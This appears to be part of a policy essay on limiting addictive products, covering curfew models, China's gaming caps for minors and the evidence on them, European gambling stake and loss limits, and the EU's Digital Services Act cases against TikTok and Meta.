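
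### When a digital curfew helps

Ichihashi and Kim state the conditions exactly, assuming that platforms can change addictiveness at no cost:

- With one platform, a curfew set at the time the user would choose on a service with no addictive features gives her the best possible outcome.
- With two or more platforms, no curfew on total time can do this, because some addictiveness always remains.
- With two or more platforms, some curfew still makes services less addictive and users better off, provided that users were not already using all the time they had.

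The last condition explains why the 60-minute curfew helps in the example. The user had been spending 120 minutes and could have spent more. If she had already been using all her free time, the theorem would not guarantee that any curfew helps.

A separate cap for each platform can work better than a cap on total use. If a user may spend at most 42 minutes on each of two platforms, neither can take time from the other, so both set addictiveness to zero. In Gao's model, however, a cap on one product leaves a triggered person free to binge on another. Per-platform caps are therefore better if the main problem is product design, and a cap on total use is better if the main problem is that people lose control and switch apps.

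People would not adopt these curfews on their own. In a version of the model with very many users, each chooses her own maximum. Her choice does not affect how platforms design their services, so by limiting herself she would lose some flexibility and gain nothing. Everyone chooses the highest maximum, although all of them would be better off if they cut back together. This argument for an outside limit differs from the one based on self-control problems, and it applies even to people who would never pay for a limit of their own.

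By the same reasoning, a curfew for a small group, say 5% of a platform's users, might not change the product much. The platform still earns most of its money from people it can keep for longer, so it may redesign the service only for the 5% or for nobody. Ichihashi and Kim don't address this because their model has a single representative user. They also leave out the enjoyment people get from having friends on the same platform, and the possibility that a platform shows more advertisements per minute when it has fewer minutes to sell.

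The case for limiting use depends on whether the features that hold people's attention make a service worse. Ichihashi and Kim also consider features that make a service both more worth joining and harder to leave, such as a better search function or funnier clips. With these features, competition always improves quality in their model, and limiting use to discourage them would be a mistake. They leave it to empirical research to establish which features are addictive in their sense, and without that research a regulator can't tell which case applies.

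### Charging users or taxing attention

A platform that charges a fixed fee earns nothing extra when people stay longer. In the model, such platforms drop addictive features completely and charge more for the better service. Ichihashi and Kim give Netflix and YouTube Premium as examples of services that don't depend on advertising.

Users don't necessarily benefit. In the example, a lone platform would charge 15.3, the full value of its service, and leave the user with no net benefit, just as the free and addictive version did. With two rivals and 42 minutes in total, each platform would charge about 8.6, leaving her with 6.8, compared with 10.7 from the free versions. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free services are always better for the user in this model if two or more platforms compete for a fixed total amount of time that costs her nothing to spend. When services are addictive, extra time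 on one of them is worth more to her, so she loses less by dropping the other, and each platform has to offer her a better deal to keep her.

The prediction that paid services drop addictive features is also too simple. Netflix charges a subscription but has autoplay, and switching it off shortened people's sessions in the experiment described earlier. In the model, users pay once, so the platform has no reason to keep them watching. A subscription service probably still gains from longer viewing, because people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel.

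Taxes are another alternative to caps. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a Pigouvian tax on attention capture, meaning a tax that makes those who cause a harm pay for it. The paper lists harms including poorer health, less control over one's own life, and damage to democracy.

Ichihashi and Kim don't study a tax on the revenue a platform earns from attention, but their model suggests when one would work. Suppose a government takes half of this revenue. If addictive features cost nothing to add, the design that captures the most time still earns the most after the tax, so the platform keeps it. If the features are costly, halving the revenue from each minute has the same effect on design as doubling their cost, and the platform may make its service less addictive. The effect of a curfew doesn't depend on this cost in the same way, because a curfew directly limits the time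 users can spend on the platform.

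## China's limits on game rewards and playing time for minors

China has tried both remedies on minors. In 2007 it ordered companies to make online games less rewarding for those who played too long, and in 2019 it added a hard cap on playing time.

### The 2007 fatigue system

In spring 2007 China's General Administration of Press and Publication (2007) and seven other bodies ordered all online game companies to have an "anti-addiction system" in use by 16 July. Companies that did not comply could lose their licences. The rule, often called the fatigue system, limited what a player could earn in a long session. The technical standard is annexed to the Chinese text of the notice, issued under the regulator's Chinese name, 新闻出版总署 (2007):

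| Accumulated playing time | Official label | Rewards | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | Healthy | Normal | Every hour |
| 3 to 5 hours | Fatigued | Half | Every 30 minutes |
| Over 5 hours | Unhealthy | None | Every 15 minutes |

Rewards included experience points, reputation, titles, items, equipment and virtual money. A character that normally earned 100 points an hour would earn 300 in three hours and 400 in five, but still only 400 in eight. The regulator reasoned that players care most about what they gain in a game, so minors who gain nothing by staying online will stop enjoying it. It defended the three-hour threshold partly by noting that a game of Go usually takes two to three hours.

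These thresholds were generous. The count reset to zero after a player had spent a total of five hours offline, so a boy could play from nine until noon on a Saturday and again from five until eight, with full rewards for all six hours. The regulator designed the system for games in which characters grow stronger through accumulated experience, as they did in most Chinese online games at the time. It suited games built on short matches less well, because a player who enjoys winning against friends loses less when the points stop.

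The system covered minors and anyone whose identity details were irregular or failed a police check, so unverified adults could also lose rewards. An earlier plan, announced in August 2005, would have halved a character's abilities after three hours of continuous play. In its coverage of the plan, the South China Morning Post gave the example of an adult who played strategy games for about five hours a day at weekends and called this his way of relaxing.

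The obvious way for minors to get around the rule was to use someone else's identity. Companies sorted players by the details they supplied and sent the details of apparent adults to the police, who checked whether the identity was real. This check didn't establish who was playing, so a child could pass by entering a parent's name and identity number. The regulator seems to have expected this, because it also required an enquiry service where people could check whether somebody else was using their identity.

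The real-name registration introduced around 2007 was for PC games, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski. By 2017, one of China's most popular games was *King of Glory*, which was played on phones. In July of that year, the games company Tencent began limiting the game's young players to one or two hours a day (Hong Kong Free Press, 2017). The government set its own cap more than two years later.

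The 2007 notice says that the system met its targets in a trial run but gives no figures for playing time. The system is therefore a clear example of limiting rewards, but not good evidence that doing so works.

### World of Warcraft's penalty becomes a bonus

The American company Blizzard had tried something similar while testing *World of Warcraft* in 2003 and 2004. GameBanshee's *Blizzard's Core Game Design Concepts* summarises a talk by Rob Pardo, one of the game's designers, who said that players' experience gains fell from 100% to 50% after a couple of hours and that test players "universally hated" it. GameBanshee's *World of Warcraft Preview*, written during the test, describes a further stage in which "exhausted" characters earned 25%. They had to log out at an inn for up to eight hours to recover fully. Some of the keenest players objected that the game was forcing them to leave.

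Blizzard changed how it described World of Warcraft's rest system without changing how quickly players levelled up. According to a second-hand account in Psychology of Games' *Framing and World of Warcraft’s Rest System* (2010), the designers doubled the experience required for everything and presented the higher rate as a bonus for being rested. For example, if a level originally took 1,000 points, killing a monster might have given 100 points to a fresh character and 50 to a tired one. After the change, the level would take 2,000 points and the monster would give 200 or 100. In both versions, the player needs 10 kills when fresh and 20 when tired.

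Players accepted the bonus, but that doesn't mean they played less. In a later keynote, Pardo said the rest system helped people who played four or five hours a week, while hardcore players stayed unrested the whole time, according to live notes by the game designer Koster in *AGC*. A bonus that builds up while players are away also gives them a reason to come back. The Chinese rule would have been harder to present as a bonus, since its last stage gave no rewards.

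### The caps of 2019 and 2021

From November 2019, game companies had to limit minors to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on a public holiday, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021, minors could play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This cut the legal maximum in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three.

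To enforce this, companies require players to register with an official identity document, and log minors out when their time is up. Fortune (2021) reported that the 2021 rules also required all online games to connect to a state anti-addiction system. Tencent told investors that minors brought in less than 3% of its gaming receipts in China. If that share was typical, minors were probably too small a group for the caps to make games less addictive in the way Ichihashi and Kim's model predicts.

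### Seven billion hours of play

The largest study of the caps, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that they worked. It used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the 2019 cap to 11 weeks after it, across over a million games and about 2.4 billion player profiles. China has fewer people than that, so many players must have had several profiles.

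Zendle and colleagues counted a profile as playing heavily if it played more than four hours a day on six days of a week. On average, 0.77% of profiles did so before the cap and 0.88% afterwards, an odds ratio of 1.14. Before seeing the data, the researchers decided that only a ratio of 2.0, a doubling of the odds, would matter in practice, so they don't claim that the cap backfired. Several countries without a cap, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden, had larger increases over the same weeks.

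Other ways of looking at the data gave much the same answer:

- Average play per profile rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.
- Among 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks, the odds of heavy play were 1.25 times higher under the cap, after allowing for a gradual decline that also appeared in 2017, when there was no cap.
- Around the stricter 2021 rule, heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles, and average play from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week.

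The main weakness is that the data don't identify minors. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If they also made up 6.4% of the heavy profiles in the Unity data, and the cap had stopped all of them from playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, an odds ratio of about 0.94. Comparing single weeks before and after the cap gives ratios from 0.61 to 1.68, so the study could easily have missed an effect this small.

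Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that heavier play among adults could have hidden a fall among minors, but they still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their data are not enough to support that conclusion. They show that the caps brought no general fall in heavy play in this part of the market, but they provide little evidence about whether 15-year-olds played less.

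The data also cover only one part of the industry. Unity's customers are thought to be mostly small developers, who may find it harder to check identities than Tencent does, and minors may have moved to their games when the large companies shut them out. An enforcement report from the city of Xiamen, 厦门市文化市场综合执法支队's *厦门某网络公司在每日二十二时至次日八时向未成年人提供网络游戏服务案*, describes an example from April 2023, when inspectors found three games on one platform that accounts registered to minors could still play and spend money on after 10 p.m.

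### Did minors play less?

Tencent said that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021, and that their share of receipts fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, GamesIndustry.biz reported. In November 2022 the main industry association declared that underage gaming addiction "has been basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022).

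But Tencent can only count the minors it recognises. If a girl switched to her father's account in September 2021, Tencent would have counted her hours as an adult's, even if she played as much as before. Tencent said that it had improved its screening for misused accounts. Some months later, a Chinese media group's research institute, 南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院, tested 20 mobile games. It reported in *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022) that all 20 had strengthened their controls, but that anyone who rented or bought an account could still play many of them.

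Surveys avoid this problem by asking young people directly. In *Restricting Video Games in China*, the economist Zhejian Wang (2026) used a national survey to compare minors with slightly older people before and after the 2021 rule, and found "substantial but incomplete compliance". In a longer working version, Wang estimates that, relative to students aged 18 and 19, the share of high school students under 18 who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58%. Their total internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, or 21%.

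The direction of the second estimate is credible, but its size is much less certain and looks too large for the game limits alone to explain. Someone who had used every minute of the 2019 allowance would have lost about 64 minutes a day in an ordinary week, and 42% of the students hadn't been playing games at all. Some students may have been exceeding the earlier cap, and others may have gone online less once their friends were no longer playing. The pandemic also affected both rounds of the survey, in 2020 and 2022, though it would distort the comparison only if it affected 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds differently.

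Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,715 pupils with an average age of just under 11 for *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*. Reported play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and 93.6% of pupils said they complied with the 2021 rule. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, well over the legal limit of three. Zhou and colleagues say the reported time may include offline games, which the rule doesn't cover. If it doesn't include them, many of the pupils who said they complied must have exceeded the limit.

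Together, the surveys indicate that the 2021 rule probably reduced minors' gaming, though by much less than Tencent's figures suggest. The Unity data are consistent with such a fall, because they would hardly show a change among a small minority of players.

### Who evaded the caps

Compliance matters most among the heaviest players. For *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (2024), Zhou, Liao and colleagues surveyed 430 young people in December 2021. They were aged 9 to 18 and had played online games for at least two hours a day before the new rule. Of these, 14% said they used a relative's identity to get around the rule, and 3% said they rented accounts. These figures are probably underestimates, because few children would want to admit breaking the law in a survey that teachers had introduced to them and their parents. Wang's working paper cites reports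 from parents and students that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts.

The 430 children had averaged 211 minutes of play a day before the 2021 rule, when the legal limit was already 90 minutes on most days. Even if they overestimated their playing time, the 2019 cap can't have restrained them much. Those who got around the 2021 rule had played even more before it, averaging 265 minutes a day. They were also more likely to live in the countryside and to say that their parents' devices often interrupted family conversations. The 2021 rule therefore seems to have worked least well for the children who most needed a limit, though most of the heavy players reported complying.

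Players can also evade the limits by technical means. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang mentions players who switched their iPhone's app store to Hong Kong or North America, or hid their location with a virtual private network. Using an identity card lent by a parent is simpler and harder to prevent. Some of these parents presumably think their child can handle more than three hours a week, and the rule gives them no lawful way to allow it.

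### What minors did instead

Zhou and colleagues asked the heavy players what they did when they wanted to play and couldn't, allowing several answers. The most common answer was watching short videos, at 59%, while 36% played sports and 32% slept. Critics of the caps often cite the 59% as evidence that children moved from games to video apps, but the researchers didn't ask how much video the players had watched before, and some of them would have been watching anyway.

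Wang's two papers disagree on whether minors replaced games with other apps. The paper based on app data finds less use of games and more of social media and e-books, but it infers use from estimated downloads and revenue and has no data on users' ages. The survey paper, which includes ages, finds no increase in short-video use among high school students. Since their total time online fell, they probably did not move all their lost gaming time to video apps. The question is still open for younger children and the heaviest players.

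The government had hoped that children would be healthier and study more, but there is little sign of either. Wang's survey shows no clear increase in study time and no detectable improvement in grades, and sleep fell by about three minutes a night. The published paper also reports tentative signs of lower mental well-being. Exam results show no consistent effect either among 19,203 final-year students in Binzhou, whose exact birthdays revealed how long the rule had applied to each of them. The exam came less than five months after the rule began, and the survey had fewer than a thousand people of high school age in each round, so smaller or slower benefits could have gone unnoticed.

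*The impact of the world's first regulatory, multi-setting intervention on sedentary behaviour* describes how China's 2021 measures limited homework and private tutoring as well as online games. A simple comparison of children's screen time before and after 2021 would therefore combine the effects of all three limits. Wang's comparison of minors with slightly older students at the same stage of school partly avoids this problem.

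The caps might do more for people they don't currently cover, such as college students. Barwick and Chen found that Chinese college students who used apps more heavily got lower grades, earned less in their first jobs and slept less, and that a student's grades and wages also suffered when roommates were heavy users. They estimate that extending the three-hour limit to college students would raise their starting wages by 0.9%. The projection assumes that adults would comply with a rule that many children evade, and it leaves out the enjoyment students would lose.

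### South Korea's night-time shutdown

From November 2011 until 2021, South Korea had a milder limit, the "Cinderella law", which barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Jiyun Choi and colleagues evaluated it in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (2018), using 2011 to 2015 survey answers from about 244,000 adolescents. They compared the change in internet use among those aged 15 or below with the change among older teenagers, whom the law did not affect.

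| Year | Change in daily internet use attributed to the law |
|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes |
| 2013 | −3.2 minutes |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes (not statistically significant) |
| 2015 | +2.2 minutes (not statistically significant) |

The law had no measurable effect on internet addiction or hours of sleep. The survey measured all internet use, so it could have missed some switching from games to other sites. A large effect was unlikely anyway, because most children under 16 are already asleep at two in the morning, and those who are awake can play earlier or borrow an adult's account. The early reductions were larger and lasted longer among girls, and among pupils who did badly at school or took little exercise. A curfew on games would still let these pupils use the rest of the internet all night.

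## Stake and loss limits in online gambling

European regulators have tried both stake limits and loss limits on adult gamblers. Gambling disorder is listed in both the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, so there is little dispute about calling it an addiction. Operators also record every bet, so researchers can measure losses in money instead of relying on people's reports of how much of their time they regret.

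### How fast a slot game takes money

A player's average loss on an online slot game depends on three numbers:

loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × share of stakes the operator keeps

Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, found that British operators kept 4.2% of the money staked on online gaming, which includes slots, casino games and bingo. In Britain a spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, so a player can fit in up to 1,440 an hour. At that speed, with the operator keeping 4.2%, the average losses are:

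| Stake per spin | Average loss per hour |
|---|---|
| £1 | £60 |
| £2 | £121 |
| £5 | £302 |
| £20 | £1,210 |

Either doubling the minimum spin time or halving the stake would halve these figures. Most people play more slowly than the minimum spin time allows, at about 500 spins an hour.

The size of the prizes affects how losses are spread among players. Two hypothetical games with a £5 stake could both return 95.8% of stakes on average, one by paying £47.90 on a tenth of spins and the other by paying £4,790 on one spin in a thousand. After 100 spins, which can take just over four minutes, the average loss is £21 on either game, but about nine in ten players of the second game have lost the full £500.

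### Britain's limits on stakes

Online slots in Britain have had a maximum stake of £5 a spin since 9 April 2025, and £2 for customers aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. These caps limit rewards, because slot prizes are normally multiples of the stake, but they don't limit how long a customer can play.

In its *Government response to consultation* (2024), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) said it chose a £5 stake limit to prevent rapid, "runaway" losses without disturbing most players, and because £5 was already the limit on comparable machines in casinos. Most respondents wanted £2 or less, but nearly all the gambling companies that responded wanted £10 and warned that a lower limit would send customers to illegal sites.

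About 20% of customers had been staking more than £5 at least once a year, but only 0.7% of those aged 25 and over did so on more than half of their spins. The limit therefore mainly stops occasional large bets. That may be useful if people make those bets while trying to win back losses, but it leaves a lot of harmful play unaffected. DCMS had earlier found that customers whom operators rated as high-risk were over-represented among people making large bets but still played mainly at low stakes. Someone who stakes £1 a spin, 500 times an hour for four hours a day, loses about £2,500 a month on average without reaching either limit.

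In support of the lower limit, the department said that young adults had the highest average problem gambling score of any age group, usually had less disposable income, and were often managing money for the first time. It also cited continuing brain development, which affects how people perceive risk, and research linking problem gambling with suicide attempts at ages 16 to 24. In the survey it used, 1% of people aged 16 to 24 had a gambling problem, compared with 0.3% of everyone surveyed. A newer official survey produces much higher figures. *New GSGB data*, by the campaigning charity Gambling with Lives, reports that 10.2% of 18 to 24-year-olds who gambled met the threshold for problem gambling. The two youth figures aren't directly comparable because the second excludes non-gamblers, but both surveys found that young people were at higher risk.

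Some respondents said the separate limit for young people was age discrimination, and others feared that it would introduce them to illegal sites. The department replied that the law allows different treatment by age when there is an objective justification. It justified the limit more by young people's vulnerability than by how they bet, because their staking patterns were similar to those of older adults.

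### The first year under the stake limits

DCMS expected the limits to cut annual revenue from online slots by £166 million, or 5.2%, but revenue has gone up. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) reports that the largest operators made £773 million from online slots in January to March 2026, 12% more than in the same months of 2025, just before the limits. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino revenue rose 14.8% over the full financial year, to £5.7 billion.

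The increase in players explains only part of this. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026), average losses on slots work out at about £54 a month per active account, up from £51 a year earlier, and the average loss per spin rose from 2.9p to 3.1p. Revenue from other online casino games, which have no stake limit, rose by 11%, so the totals show no sign of a large move from slots to those games.

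None of this proves that the limits failed. Revenue might have risen faster without them, and the totals don't separate young adults or people who used to make large bets. Slots sessions lasting over an hour fell by 12%, but some operators had changed how they measure a session, so that figure is weak evidence too.

The National Centre for Social Research is running an evaluation that combines surveys, interviews, diaries kept by young gamblers and data from several operators, with a report due by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*). It would be most useful to follow people who had regularly staked more than the new maximum and check whether they lost less in total or just played for longer.

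### Norway's cap on losses

In Norway, customers of Norsk Tipping, the state-owned monopoly operator, can lose at most 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month across all its games, with lower limits for the riskiest ones. Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers* describes a reduction to 2,000 kroner for people under 20. According to SBC News (2025), the company lowered the limits for younger customers again in January 2025 but kept the general maximum unchanged for those aged 25 and over.

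Norsk Tipping can enforce loss limits because it verifies each player's identity and can add up their losses from every game. It also telephones players who seem to be at risk, as *How Norsk Tipping prevents problem gambling among online casino players* (2023) explains.

The evidence on heavy losers is encouraging but thin. Norsk Tipping once halved its loss limit for online casino games and similar products within 12 months. In Focus Gaming News' *Norsk Tipping cuts monthly loss limits again*, the company's head of responsible gaming, Bjørn Helge Hoffmann, says the share of high-risk players fell after the first cut, but a core group still lost a lot. This is an operator's account of its own policy, and it has no comparison group.

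A University of Bergen survey found that gambling problems in Norway had halved since 2019, according to Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*. Over the same period, Norway also restricted advertising and the availability of gambling and blocked more payments to foreign sites, so the survey can't show how much of the improvement came from the country's loss limits.

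There is no sign so far of a mass move to unlicensed sites. Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* reports that the regulator estimates these sites had 22 to 28% of the market for the riskiest online casino-style games in 2024, down from 35% in 2023. The regulator attributes the fall to its blocking of sites and payments. Some of the few players who reach the cap could still have moved to unlicensed sites even though the total fell, and the regulator was worried enough about these players to issue a warning in 2026, reported in SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026).

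### Germany's cap on deposits

Germany's treaty on gambling limits each player's deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed operators. Germany has many such operators, and if each had a separate limit, a player with accounts at four of them could deposit four times as much. A shared limit requires some way of combining the operators' records.

A deposit cap controls losses less precisely than a loss cap. Under a deposit cap of €1,000 a month, a gambler who deposits €1,000, breaks even and withdraws the money has used up the month's allowance without losing anything. But if the account still holds €1,000 from the previous month, the gambler can deposit another €1,000 and lose €2,000.

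The best available evidence on German players comes from before the limit applied across operators. In *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, a survey of online slots players, most supported a maximum deposit limit, but those who deposited and bet more liked it less. Of those who said they had reached the limit, 42% said they had carried on gambling elsewhere, and they were heavier gamblers than the rest. Some may have gone to another licensed company, which a working cross-operator cap would prevent, so the 42% is not an estimate of how many moved to illegal sites.

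Sweden had the same problem with a weekly deposit limit during the pandemic. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* surveyed heavy gamblers who had reached the limit with one operator. Many then gambled with other companies, as Gao's model predicts, and online casino play elsewhere was especially common among those at risk.

Gamblers who reach a cross-operator cap can still turn to illegal sites. *UKGC Study* (2026) reports on British bank data showing that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal gambling sites also used licensed ones. Among repeat users of the illegal sites, 45% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual threshold for problem gambling. According to the Gambling Commission, 2.4% of all British adults scored that high in 2025. The people who most need a cap therefore often already know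 of illegal sites, although the study doesn't show that limits caused them to use those sites.

### Limits that gamblers set themselves

Norsk Tipping's customers also have to choose a personal loss limit before they play. This avoids low uptake, which was a severe problem for phone limits before the American trial. The average choice is 3,600 kroner a month, less than a fifth of the general maximum, so for many people the personal limit is the one that restricts their losses.

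Loss limits that players set themselves probably matter least for the heaviest players. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* compared the limits that Norwegian players set in 2021 with their gambling in 2023. Those who had set higher limits placed more bets, had worse net results and were more likely to be at risk, and the pattern was clearest among men. Limits had no clear link to spending. The obvious explanation is that people who intend to gamble heavily choose limits too high to restrict them. The study can't show whether a lower limit would have changed their gambling.

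A limit that the company sets can be just as loose. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied two years of records from 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin, which capped deposits. Only 160 of them (0.3%) exceeded a limit. These customers had been placing more and larger bets than the others, and their gambling afterwards was, if anything, slightly worse.

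### Where the revenue comes from

A low cap on losses would threaten operators' income much more than it would affect most of their customers. Forrest and McHale analysed a year of records, to June 2019, from 139,152 accounts at seven British operators, weighted to represent about 10 million. They ranked customers by the total amount staked:

| Customers | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
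| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom half | 0.5% |

Based on Forrest and McHale's figures, customers in the top 1% lost an average of about £10,300 each over the year at a single operator. Capping their losses at £250 a month each would have removed at least a quarter of all revenue, unless other customers made up the difference. Forrest and McHale conclude that even quite high limits, applied effectively, would make these businesses unviable at their current size.

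Estimates of how much gambling revenue comes from people with gambling problems vary widely, and high spending alone doesn't mean someone has a problem. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, includes a Finnish national survey and a study of online casino accounts. *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*, from a campaign site, reports on research in Connecticut. Parallel Parliament (2025) records an MP citing a House of Lords committee's estimate for Britain.

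| Market | People counted | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut lottery | About 2% of people, with severe problems | 12.4% of revenue |
| Finland, all gambling | 2.8% of gamblers, with problems | 18.8% of spending |
| Connecticut sports betting | About 2% of people, with severe problems | 51% of revenue |
| British gambling industry | 5% of customers, with problems or at risk | 60% of profits |
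| Online casino games | Customers with gambling problems | Over 70% of revenue |

Much of the range reflects real differences between products, since lotteries depend less on problem gamblers than fast, continuous games do. Some of it comes from definitions, because the British figure includes people who are only at risk. Surveys also introduce errors. In a test cited by Forrest and McHale, 514 customers of an Australian betting site reported their results for the past 30 days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure.

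Even on the lower estimates, an operator loses money if it succeeds in helping these customers. A company that wants to protect them may also fear losing them to a rival or an illegal site. Voluntary limits are therefore likely to be loose.

### Finding the gamblers in difficulty

British operators use algorithms that monitor each account for signs of risk and can intervene without human involvement. The account data that Forrest and McHale obtained listed every sports bet and summarised slots and casino play in 15-minute intervals. Operators contacted customers 5.2 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 32% more than a year earlier, and most contacts were automated. Automated contacts grew, which the Gambling Commission attributes to changes in the algorithms, while direct contacts by operators fell by 9%.

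An increase in messages doesn't show that the algorithms are accurate. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the operators' risk scores with an independent assessment of the same customers. DCMS calls the scores only the best available proxy for harm.

The Finnish survey illustrates how hard it is to detect problem gamblers from spending alone. The 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most included 46% of all problem gamblers, and 29% of these top spenders had a gambling problem. Among 10,000 gamblers, a rule that flagged the top spenders would pick out 420 people, of whom about 120 would have a problem and 300 would not. The rule would miss roughly 160 problem gamblers.

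A good algorithm should do better, because it can also use the timing and pattern of bets. But each operator sees only its own accounts, so a customer who loses £200 at each of ten companies may not appear at risk to any of them. A mistaken flag also does more harm when it triggers a hard cap than when it triggers a message.

*Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reports that Britain's regulator will phase in financial checks on high-spending online customers. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026) summarises the regulator's case that high spenders are two to five times as likely to show signs of trouble with debt. The checks would help to separate people who can afford heavy losses from those who can't.

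### Why feeds are harder to regulate

A gambling operator can calculate a customer's net loss exactly, and a regulator can cap it directly. A video app can record minutes of use, but not how many of them the user regrets. Net loss is therefore much closer than minutes of use to the harm a regulator wants to prevent, although it is still an imperfect measure, since one person may be able to afford losing £300 on an enjoyable evening while another needs it for next week's rent.

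At worst, a person can scroll for all 24 hours of a day, whereas a gambler can lose years of savings in one night and borrow to continue. Even a generous loss cap can prevent a loss of that size. An equally generous cap on a feed, such as five hours a day, would not affect someone who loses ninety minutes to it every evening.

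## The European Union's action against reward schemes and endless feeds

Minutes of use are a poor measure of harm, so a regulator can instead act on the features that keep people scrolling. The European Commission, which enforces much of the European Union's law on platforms, has mostly taken this approach. Its main tool is the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to look for "systemic risks" in their own design, including addictive effects, and to reduce them. The Act does not list forbidden features. A second, proposed law, the Digital Fairness Act, would let adults switch some features off.

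### TikTok Lite's points

In April 2024 TikTok launched a separate app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for completing "tasks", such as watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends to join. The legal scholar Mbioh (2025), in *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, calls this an extrinsic inducement, meaning a reward separate from the activity itself, unlike the enjoyment of a funny clip.

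The scheme was roughly the reverse of the American trial, in which Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they stayed off certain apps, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. If people respond as strongly to being paid to use an app, a reward worth $1 an hour would add about 22 minutes a day, and more later as the habit built up. The apps and users were different, so this is only a rough guide to what even small payments might do.

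The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) sets out the Commission's objections to the programme. TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the law requires before such a launch. The Commission also thought the programme might stimulate addictive behaviour and harm users' physical and mental health. It was most worried about minors, who may be more sensitive to such rewards. It opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later.

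On 5 August, 105 days after the case began, the Commission made two commitments by TikTok legally binding. TikTok would withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and it would not launch another that got around the withdrawal. Breaking either commitment would in itself breach the Digital Services Act and could lead to a fine. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok said it was pleased with the amicable outcome.

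The TikTok Lite case limited only rewards. Users lost the points but kept the videos and could watch for as long as they liked. It was also an unusually easy case, because the programme was only a few weeks old, so hardly anyone had come to rely on it, and TikTok had skipped the required risk assessment. As Mbioh points out, the Commission's immediate concern was to stop the launch until TikTok had assessed the risks, and it did not rule that paying people to watch is unlawful in itself. The case also doesn't show how much less people watch once such rewards end.

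### The findings against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that four features of TikTok's main app breached the Digital Services Act: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It believes these features put users' brains into "autopilot mode" and can lead to compulsive behaviour.

The European Commission drew on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and replies to its questions, and on published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The Commission's announcement gives no figure for how much any feature increases people's use. The experiments described earlier support acting on autoplay and the personalised recommender more strongly than acting on notifications.

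The Commission also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in its own data, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Time spent at night is probably the better sign, judging by the Chinese study that matched viewing logs to a questionnaire.

The Commission thought TikTok's existing screen-time tools and parental controls were too weak, because users can easily dismiss the tools and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. The Commission's proposed remedies combine reward limitation with a consumption cap. TikTok would disable infinite scroll "over time" (which could mean as a session goes on, or in stages over several months), adapt its recommender and introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night. The breaks would be a soft cap if users could skip them and a hard cap if they could not.

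TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that it told their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta.

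Both sets of findings are preliminary, and each company can respond before the Commission decides whether there was a breach. The Commission is examining similar questions at Snapchat.

The preamble to the Digital Services Act may limit what the Commission can order in a final decision. Recital 86 requires platforms' measures against systemic risks to "avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of their service". Mbioh infers that the Commission can't force a platform to remove a feature if a milder measure, such as a setting that turns autoplay off, would reduce the risk as much. On this reading, the Commission needs evidence that milder measures don't work.

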